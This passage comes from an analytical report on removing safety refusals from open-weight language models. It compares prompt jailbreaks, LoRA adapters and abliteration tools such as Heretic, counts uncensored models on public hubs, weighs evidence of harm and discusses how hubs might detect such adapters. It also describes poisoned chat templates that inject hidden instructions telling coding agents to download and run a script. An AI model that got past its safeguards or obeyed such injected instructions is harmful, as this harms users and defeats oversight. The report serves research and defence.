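The experiment probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is. The team had trained the model to refuse questions on harmless subjects, and those refusals may be easier to undo than a developer's safety training. They then removed the refusals by training the model on correct answers in the same subjects, which could have protected its scores. A typical jailbreak adapter isn't trained on correct answers to the kinds of questions its users will ask.

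A further test relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. The team reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. PAIR and a similar method then got answers more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%, a much smaller loss than on Llama but still a substantial one. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about smugglers' pay in detail and answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20.

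### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. They gave five Claude models harmless science questions, mostly about biology, with and without each jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a careful attacker might. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

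Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size, since the jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as on its smaller versions. The results may differ because the studies used different jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study hide the question in a cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In the earlier study, methods that rewrite the request caused the heaviest losses. If the rewriting muddles the question, even a more capable model may answer the muddled version. Both results could be right, but the Anthropic study covers only one company's models.

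Jailbreaks reduced the Claude models' performance more on questions that need more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. Longer jailbreak prompts also tended to reduce performance more.

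An adapter adds no text to the request, so it avoids this source of error, but changing the weights can also damage the model's performance. By the same formula, Volkov's LoRA training imposed a tax on school mathematics of about 11% for the smaller Llama 3 and about 5% for the larger one. These figures are close to the 7.7% for Opus 4.6, but the models and tests differ too much to rank the two methods. On weaker models, the evidence favours adapters over most prompts. On the strongest models, a well-chosen prompt now reduces performance so little that an adapter could hardly improve on it for short questions.

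### Convenience or access?

If simple prompts already jailbreak an open-weight model, an adapter adds little beyond convenience. Two results support this argument. When Souly and colleagues tried all 37 methods on every request and kept the best reply each time, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.96 out of 1. Volkov described his HarmBench success rates on Llama 3 as comparable to those of the top jailbreaks on that benchmark.

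The 0.96 score makes prompts look easier to use than they are. A person would have to try dozens of methods on each request and recognise the best reply to get that result, and someone who can judge the replies that well has less need of them. No single method averaged more than 0.74 on that model, and most scored below 0.2. The requests were also fairly easy, since the researchers chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

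Lermen and colleagues compared an adapter with a simple prompt on Llama 2-Chat models. The original models refused 35% to 55% of harmful instructions when given the prompt. The adapted 7B and 70B models refused none with the same prompt, and the adapted 70B model refused about 1% without it. This is good evidence that the adapter reduced refusals more than that prompt did, but the researchers tested only one prompt and counted refusals without checking whether the answers were right.

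A difference in refusal rates matters more when a task takes many requests. Suppose a task needs ten answers and each request has a 45% chance of refusal. The chance of getting all ten is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. With a 1% chance of refusal, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This overstates the practical difference, because a user can reword a refused request and try again. Still, someone who wants to automate a long task might care about a lower refusal rate, even if it looks like a mere convenience.

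The argument is therefore strongest for a patient, skilled person with a few short questions, and weaker for a beginner or someone running thousands of requests. These results come from Llama models released between 2023 and 2024. An adapter would make more of a difference on an open-weight model that resisted prompt jailbreaks better.

A direct test would use one current open-weight model with its developer's own safety training. Researchers would put the same questions, with known answers, to the original model with prompt jailbreaks and to the adapted model without them. Let A(k) be the share of questions the adapted model answers correctly within k attempts, and P(k) the share the original model answers correctly within k attempts using prompts. The gap is:

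G(k) = A(k) − P(k)

If the gap is wide at one attempt but has closed by the tenth, the adapter mostly saves effort. If it is still wide after hundreds of attempts, the adapter gives answers that the prompts don't. The questions should include tasks with many steps, where prompts seem to do the most damage.

The test would also need human participants, because a program's success after trying hundreds of prompts is weak evidence of what a beginner could do in an afternoon. One group of beginners could get the adapter, another a collection of published prompts, and a third only a search engine. The third group would show whether people could find the same answers online, which would make even a large gap between adapters and prompts less important.

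## Do people share adapters or whole modified models?

People mainly share whole models that no longer refuse harmful requests, often quantised so that they run on a home computer. These downloads are typically dozens of times larger than an adapter. In 2024, Volkov described how an attacker could use a small file to strip the guardrails from anyone's copy of Llama 3, but most of the thousands of safety-removed models that researchers have since counted on public hubs are whole models. Nobody seems to have counted how many adapters circulate alongside them.

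### What 10a Labs found

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. It searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, using 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 known prolific producers. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (download pages with their files), then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. About 30% were rejected as false hits, leaving 12,360.

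| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, whose makers removed the refusals | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed repackagings of existing safety-removed models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Blends of safety-removed models with other models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious | 178 | 1% |

No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many models it missed or mislabelled. The totals also count repositories, so the same weights can be counted several times. The exact figures are uncertain, but repackagings outnumber originals by so much that moderate errors wouldn't change which group is larger.

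Each original has about 2.4 repackagings on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine times each. Without that producer, the overall average falls to about 1.9.

The people who remove models' refusals are mostly different from those who repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged other people's models, but three of them produced 52% of the repackagings. One of the three takes requests from the public and has partly automated the work. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, a small share of which have had their safeguards removed.

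10a Labs saw no sign that the people who make modified models coordinate with those who redistribute them. Someone can remove a model's refusals and upload the result, and a stranger may then convert it into formats that suit different machines. Those copies stay up even if the original disappears.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the company also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a safety-removed model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that depends on the missing safeguards. That last category is loosely defined, so the 25% may include applications that aren't tools for crime. The company called the rest ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all the applications. Most of the projects seem to have attracted little attention, since they averaged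 about seven stars each, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and had about 11,600 in total.

The applications also suggest how people obtain the models. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own library of ready-made ones. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of safety-removed models, is used in 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its default place in Ollama's library.

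### Nobody has counted the adapters

10a Labs lists LoRA adapters among the techniques for removing safeguards but doesn't count them separately. GPT-5 would probably have classified an unmerged adapter as an original, because the adapter's maker had removed the refusals. Originals make up 28% of the repositories, so adapters can make up no more than that. The real share is probably much lower, because a large part of the originals came from abliteration, which usually produces a full set of edited weights.

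An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025. It recorded each model's file format and precision, and whether the model was a blend, but it had no category for adapters.

At least 53.5% of the repositories held files in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model for use on ordinary computers. The most common model size was about 8.1 billion parameters, and the most common repository size was 15.8 GB, which is about what such a model takes up at two bytes per weight. The typical upload was therefore a full model, although the rest could include a smaller group of adapters.

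Sokhansanj also checked whether models with these labels had lost their refusals. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. Some of the requests broke rules specific to China or the European Union, so the percentages don't measure help with dangerous acts alone. The test still shows that the labels usually indicate a real drop in refusals, though an "uncensored" model may refuse some requests.

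Both counts cover public uploads, and 10a Labs left out private repositories, direct downloads and the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee. The counts therefore don't show whether people send each other adapters privately. An adapter's small size would be most useful there, because many messaging services accept a 100 MB file but not a 16 GB one.

Researchers should at least be able to count how many public repositories contain adapters, by searching the ones they have already identified for the configuration file that normally comes with one. Comparing downloads as well as uploads would test Volkov's idea better, because one popular adapter could matter more than many that nobody uses.

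### Why a larger file can be easier to share

People can share abliterated models as adapters. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with a rank-one change, which takes even fewer numbers per matrix to store than a rank-8 adapter. People who upload the full weights are sharing a much bigger file than they need to.

The bigger file is only a small inconvenience for most users. The table shows download times for the two sizes of Llama 3 on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, assuming a 100 MB adapter and models quantised to a quarter of their original size.

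| What the user downloads | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter only, if the user has the base model | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Adapter and quantised base model | 5.5 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Merged and quantised model | 5.3 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Merged model, not quantised | 21 minutes | 3.1 hours |

An adapter for the smaller Llama 3 saves a few minutes, but only for someone who already has the right base model. The saving is larger for very large models. Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB at two bytes per weight, and Palisade's main download for its modified version is an adapter. But few people can run a model that large. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, where an adapter saves the least.

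Unlike someone using a merged model, the user of an adapter also has to match it to the right base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a check of 80 public adapters, chosen at random from two model families. Only six passed for the base model the researchers had specified. Most of the failures were made for a different base model, and others barely changed the weights. The sample included adapters for all purposes, not just jailbreaking, and many of the mismatched ones may work well on the model they were made for. Still, the result is a fair picture of what someone faces when they pick an adapter from a hub without checking it.

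A merged copy can also let users avoid an access check. Some developers, including Meta, require people to accept conditions or share their details before downloading a model. Sokhansanj points out that other people who upload versions of the same model don't necessarily require this.

Many home users rely on programs such as Ollama that offer complete models from a list and may need an adapter in their own format before they can load it. The growth of applications on GitHub suggests that such obstacles matter. People created about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and months before a surge in new safety-removed models. 10a Labs concludes that applications depend more on how easily people can run a model than on how many models exist. The evidence is mostly the timing, and more capable base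 models could also have contributed to the rise.

People do share adapters widely when adapters suit their needs. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters such as LoRA, and their use has grown with successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes how thousands of people made adapters for image models, many for particular artistic styles. Someone who makes pictures may want to switch between dozens of styles on one base model, but a person who wants a language model that doesn't refuse usually wants that one change all the time and has little reason to keep it in a separate file.

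Across the whole hub, quantised models have recently overtaken models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Longpre and colleagues examined the most downloaded models of each week and found that quantised models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while the share for parameter-efficient fine-tuning rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. These figures include image and audio models and cover all purposes, so they are only background to the market for language models with their safeguards removed.

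### Do people use the compressed copies?

Sokhansanj doubts the compressed (quantised) versions get much use. They made up 47.5% of the repositories he studied but only 10.1% of the downloads he could track. He argues that people prefer full-precision models, partly because they can modify them further without losing quality. He thinks most of the quantised copies are there in case someone needs them. 10a Labs, however, sees repackaging as the step that makes a model available in practice.

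His figure of 10.1% for quantised models' share of downloads is probably too low, because he inferred quantisation from names and tags and counted any model without such a label as full precision. In his data, one account received 21.5% of all tracked downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest repackager of safety-removed models. If most of its downloads were of quantised models, their share of all downloads must have been above 10.1%.

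Hugging Face's figures also miss models that people get through Ollama, and they count downloads, not users. One person's cloud server can add many downloads by fetching the same model every time it starts. So it is unclear whether the typical user runs a compressed copy or the full-precision version. But both surveys mostly describe complete models, and neither suggests that adapters are the main way people get a model without refusals.

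### From fine-tuning to abliteration

The shift from LoRA training to abliteration as a way to remove refusals has probably made adapters less common. LoRA training produces an adapter, which stays separate unless its maker merges it into the model, whereas someone who abliterates a model usually has to take an extra step to share the change as an adapter.

Abliterated models now outnumber models whose guardrails people removed in other ways, according to research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, cites this research and puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

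Much of the recent growth followed the November 2025 release of Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. Until then, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals or of fine-tuning. With Heretic, a user needs neither, and the process can take as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs found 132 models made with Heretic in November, 55.5% of that month's originals.

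People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and nearly four times as many, about 338 a month, in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one original grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. In the first months of 2026, 54% of new originals were made with it. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 155 originals a month in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic, because 21% of all originals in the study had no sign of the technique used, and another 17% had a mention of abliteration but not of a particular tool. But part of the apparent increase could be a longer trend, since the earlier average covers almost two years in which output may already have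 been rising.

The tool's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. Just under half published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods, and the tool's users published 4.6 each on average. Someone with an automated tool can run it again on each new release. The tool also removes some of the reason to share an adapter, because sharing saves other people less work if making a modified model takes minutes and little skill.

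Development of Heretic reportedly stopped in November 2026. Copies of the program still work on the models they already support, but without updates they may fail on new models that are built differently. The supply of models with their safeguards removed may therefore slow unless someone else maintains the program or writes a replacement.

### Why the totals differ

The published totals range from a few thousand to more than 12,000, mainly because researchers count different things. 10a Labs' count of safety-removed models is 3,471 with only originals, 4,018 with blends added, and 12,182 with repackagings added as well. The count of originals is closest to the number of times someone removed a model's refusals, and the largest count is closest to the number of places where people can download the results. The figure of over 6,000 in the WXXI News report covers one technique and probably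 includes repackaged copies whose names mention abliteration.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of ordinary models, excludes compressed re-uploads when counting the models derived from each base model, because they would inflate the totals. The same rule would remove about two thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs data.

Search terms and dates explain more of the gap. Sokhansanj had no starting date, so he included models from 2023 that 10a Labs left out, but he stopped two months before Heretic appeared. His search terms included "roleplay", which also finds models for interactive fiction whose makers may never have tried to remove refusals. He also kept models that his filters left ambiguous. But keyword searches miss any model with its safeguards removed if its page doesn't use one of the keywords. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025)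 instead used machine learning on the links between models, and identified more than 11,000 with safeguards removed.

Hugging Face's records don't show whether people mostly share adapters or whole modified models. *We Should Chart an Atlas* reports that fewer than 30% of models there list the model they derive from, and over half have no description page. The hub also has no single label for quantised models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had to identify them from words in their names and tags. Researchers often have little more than names to help them tell whether two uploads contain the same modified model.

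## What harm has followed from removed safeguards?

Researchers know much more about what safety-removed models will output than about the damage they have caused. Tests show that these models answer dangerous requests, and surveys show that people build applications on them, including some for crime. But an answer may be wrong, the user may not act on it, or a web search may have turned up the same information. And because the models run on private machines, investigators may not learn that one was used in a crime.

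### What the models will say

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested modified versions of models from Google and Meta. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse. The Financial Times also used Heretic to make its own version of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. That version discussed subjects the original had refused to discuss.

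The article gives no refusal rates and no expert assessment of the answers, so it is better evidence that the models comply with unsafe requests than that their answers are useful. One question to the Llama model was how toxic a certain poison is, the sort of figure found in reference works. Sokhansanj's earlier test does give a rate, with modified models complying with 80% of unsafe requests.

Accuracy matters more for some harmful requests than for others. Wrong instructions for a weapon may be useless, but a story that sexualises a child is harmful as soon as the model writes it, and a scam message only has to be convincing. For abusive content and fraud, a model that complies is most of what a person needs. Tests of compliance are therefore a better guide to the risk from these uses than to the risk from weapons.

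### Multiplying knowledge by willingness

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure both at once. This is the paper behind FAR.AI's software for testing models with their refusals removed. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as:

E = A × C

A is the model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge, and C is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

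gap = E(safeguards removed) − E(original)

The team measured A with a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them probably also knows related harmful information. For C, the team wrote openly dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and used an automatic judge to decide whether the model complied. The team used separate tests because it knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing one could help an attacker.

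The main results come from five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with as many as 95%. At 95% compliance, E would be about 0.52 for a model with the lowest accuracy and 0.81 for one with the highest. E stayed below 0.05 for all the original models except Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the others.

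The gap widens as models grow, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A developer who tests only the original version could conclude that a large model is no more dangerous than a small one. As far as Dombrowski's team could tell from public documents in 2025, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models only with the safeguards in place.

The formula overstates the ability of weak models. Each question has four options, so a model that only guesses gets 25% right and would score almost 0.25 if it always complied. Without guessing, the smallest model would answer about 40% of the questions correctly instead of 55%, and the largest would answer about 80% instead of 85%, twice as many as the smallest.

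E could also be too high for large models. The researchers warn that it overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than the harmless ones in the test. They also found that fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of replies to simple trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. This loss doesn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Suppressing the refusal direction left the quality of replies nearly unchanged, so a model's usefulness to an attacker may depend on how someone removed its refusals.

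### What beginners managed in a laboratory

A model may be able to answer written questions and still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how much models help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

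The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group finished. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the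 AI group was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

In the participants' conversations, the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in a harder task, which helps explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Removing refusals wouldn't have corrected the models' mistakes or taught anyone to handle equipment.

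The trial compared AI models with the internet alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing refusals. No participant used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Since open-weight models have tended to be less capable than the best hosted ones, such a model would probably have helped even less in mid-2025. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for beginners at that time, but much weaker evidence about the models people can download now.

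### Who uses the models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* set out to find the models behind criminal AI services. The researchers could not test every candidate, because Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take 13 years. Instead, they traced the models' ancestry by building a graph of models and datasets, with links that recorded how each one was derived from others, for example by fine-tuning, merging, compression or copying.

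The study started with 1,218 models and 89 datasets already labelled as uncensored, along with 82 datasets labelled as censored. A machine-learning program then labelled the rest using the links among models and datasets and the text on their download pages. For instance, a model is probably uncensored if its page doesn't mention safeguards but lists an uncensored parent and a toxic training dataset.

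The graph contained 17,104 models, and the program identified 11,598 of them as uncensored. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 of these and confirmed every one, so it is unlikely that more than about 3.5% of the labels, or some 400 models, are wrong. The check did not measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

The study calls a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or they never existed. The most downloaded model it counts, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and never had safeguards. The total of 11,598 models therefore includes some that had no safeguards to remove, and the download figures don't measure demand for removing them.

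The researchers then searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications, 52 of which used uncensored models. One, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The researchers found another 229 applications on GitHub, most of which offered uncensored chat. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings about uncensored models. Experienced members there taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid services for criminals.

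This is direct evidence that criminals are interested in the models, but the study defines crime broadly, grouping sexual role play and sexual stories with hacking and malicious code as "cybercriminal activities". Some of the role play involved child sexual abuse, but much of the rest may be fiction for adults. 10a Labs used a narrower definition in its own survey and classed 25% of the applications it found on GitHub as malicious.

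The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying AI models that people run on machines left open to the internet. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they found hundreds of models whose guardrails someone had explicitly removed. They could read the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to behave, in about a quarter of all the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That percentage covers ordinary models as well as modified ones, and a prompt shows what the operator wanted but not whether anyone was harmed.

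Downloads suggest a much larger audience. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. The number of people who downloaded them is certainly smaller, and most of those people may have no harmful purpose.

### From use to damage

WXXI News reports two cases that come closer to actual harm. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone asked how to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another member recommended Heretic. Both cases are anecdotal. The first rests on an anonymous person's claim, and for the second, WXXI does not report whether the person followed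 the recommendation or defrauded anyone.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, worries more about modified models encouraging users than informing them. He described models that responded with cheerful enthusiasm to talk of building a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. None of the experiments on answer quality would detect this danger, because a model can encourage someone without giving useful information. But the risk isn't unique to modified models. According to the same report, people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence, and some parents accuse such chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

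A fair comparison would show whether incidents are more frequent or more serious among users of modified models. Nobody can currently calculate the rate of incidents, because the number of people using these models and what they ask are unknown. Evidence is also easier to find for some harms than for others. A nonconsensual sexual image can be found and traced to a type of model, but advice given in a private conversation usually leaves no public record.

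### Malware for the downloader

Some of the clearest evidence of harm concerns the people who download these models. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were labelled "uncensored" or something similar, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

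Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, contained a hidden program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The attacker had placed it after the model's weights, in a part of the file the software never reads, so the model ran normally. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The model then began its replies with a command for the user to run that would start the hidden program.

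The other three models targeted coding agents, AI systems that can run commands on a computer. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. This instruction did not appear in the user's chat window.

The "victims" in the report's title are downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. A download also doesn't mean an infection. Someone who downloaded one of the first two models before 26 November and never updated it had the hidden program but no message asking them to start it. According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when the download count had reached 2,807.

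Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. Measured against the roughly 12,000 safety-removed models that 10a Labs counted, it is about one in 2,400. The two counts cover different dates, and a scan detects only the tricks it is designed to find. Still, the risk for people who want an uncensored model seems to be low but well above the average for the hub.

Models without refusals are useful bait because developers don't publish official versions of them, so users have to trust a stranger. Ordinary Llama and Gemma models are available from their developers. Attackers also use other bait. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that stole data from Windows users. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) put its downloads at about 244,000,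 a figure the attackers had probably inflated. It also listed six related uploads, only one of which had "uncensored" in its name.

A separate adapter can be somewhat safer in this respect. Safetensors, a common format for adapters, prevents the hidden-program trick because its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. But a malicious chat template can still come in a separate file beside the adapter, and the format doesn't stop the backdoors Lelle tested, which are in the weights themselves.

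### What does a missing refusal add?

Since people can cause harm without a safety-removed model, the risk to measure is the increase over what they could do anyway. For a given person and a given harmful aim, we can write this as:

added risk = P(removed) − max[P(search), P(prompt), P(untrained)]

Each P is the person's chance of success with one resource: a safety-removed model, a web search, a prompt jailbreak on the original model, or a model that never had safety training. The subtraction uses the best alternative because a determined person would use it. The added risk can be close to zero even when the model's answers are dangerous.

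The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 the internet helped beginners with laboratory work nearly as much as the best AI models did. That is less reassuring for tasks where the user can use the model's output directly. A search engine can explain how scams work, but it doesn't write a thousand personalised messages or hold a conversation with the target. An ordinary model may do some of this if the user conceals the purpose, which again reduces how much removing the safeguards adds.

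Prompt jailbreaks are a weaker alternative to removing safeguards when a task takes thousands of requests. The models without safety training are old; Mistral-7B-v0.1, for example, dates from 2023. If the most capable new releases all come with safety training, a person who wants current abilities without refusals has to use a jailbreak or remove the safeguards. Removal is also quick. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

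The added risk should therefore grow as open-weight models improve, at least in comparison with web search. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, puts these models less than a year behind the best hosted ones, according to WXXI News. The lag matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without refusals. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If an open-weight model reaches that level within a year, removing its refusals would help an attacker far more than removing Llama 2's did.

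Jailbreak adapters may add little danger beyond that of prompt jailbreaks, since the strongest models in Anthropic's experiments lost little accuracy when jailbroken. If the same holds for open-weight models, the danger would come mainly from releasing a capable model, whether or not anyone then removed its refusals.

### The case for models without refusals

People also have good reasons to want these models. A security tester may need working attack code to check whether a company's systems can withstand it, and a model that refuses every such request is little use for the job. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Hunter said that police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Safety researchers need them too. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, had to remove the safeguards to measure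 the safety gap.

The usual reply is that these groups don't need public downloads, and Palisade already makes researchers request its modified Llama models. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a student or independent tester may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose. Restricting the finished models would also achieve little while anyone can make one in ten minutes. GitHub defends hosting code that could be used to develop malware or exploits by saying it has educational value and benefits the security community overall.

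Weidmann compares an AI model to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what it may discuss, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent.

This argument has some merit. Developers' refusals do cover harmless requests, as users often complain, and some may reflect a government's rules on political speech. Running a model privately doesn't remove these refusals, because they are built into the weights. But the argument supports removing particular refusals more strongly than removing all of them. A person who wants frank answers about politics doesn't need a model that will also write about child abuse or help with a chemical attack, and current removal methods mostly don't distinguish between these kinds of requests.

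Weidmann could answer that any selective method needs someone to choose which refusals stay, and that he objects to this power. Users could make that choice on their own computers, but then nothing would stop a malicious user from removing every refusal. The weight of his objection depends largely on what the models can do. If a model is too weak to help much with an attack, the loss of free inquiry is easily the more serious concern. That is harder to argue as the abilities restricted by the refusals become more dangerous.

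## Can a model hub tell which adapters remove safeguards?

A model hub can easily find jailbreak adapters whose makers label them openly. It can probably find many of the others by loading each one and sending the model harmful requests, but this takes far more computing. Inferring an adapter's purpose from its numbers alone is fast and promising, but researchers have tried this mostly on small collections of adapters they made themselves. None of these checks can show whether the maker meant to remove the model's refusals.

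### Why malware scanning doesn't help

Hubs already scan what people upload. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. The scanner looks for code that could attack the downloader's computer.

Much of this risk comes from pickle, an older format for saving models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so attackers can add their own. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two checks. An ordinary antivirus program scans each file, and a second tool lists the outside code that a pickle file calls and highlights anything suspicious.

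A jailbreak adapter doesn't need to contain any code. Many adapters come in the safetensors format, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that such a file holds only a simple header and raw numbers, so loading it cannot run a program. If a scanner passes a jailbreak adapter in this format, the result is correct, because the file is harmless to the computer. The danger is what the model will write once the software has added those numbers to its weights, and antivirus programs don't check the model's output.

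### Names, descriptions and declared origins

The easiest useful check is to search the names and descriptions on download pages. This finds adapters whose makers labeled them so that people could find them, which anyone publishing a jailbreak adapter for strangers to use has a reason to do. Sokhansanj's tests suggest that the labels are fairly reliable, but the hub still needs to check the matches, because 10a Labs' search also returned many false hits.

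The search misses adapters with vague names or no description. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says a description page is optional, and an adapter loads without one.

Some files also contain a record of how the maker trained the adapter. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to find adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They examined 63,288 adapters for image generators on a large hosting platform. Almost every adapter had a known base model, but only 21% had a detailed training record. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The amount of detail depended largely on which training software the maker had used, so a missing record is not suspicious in itself.

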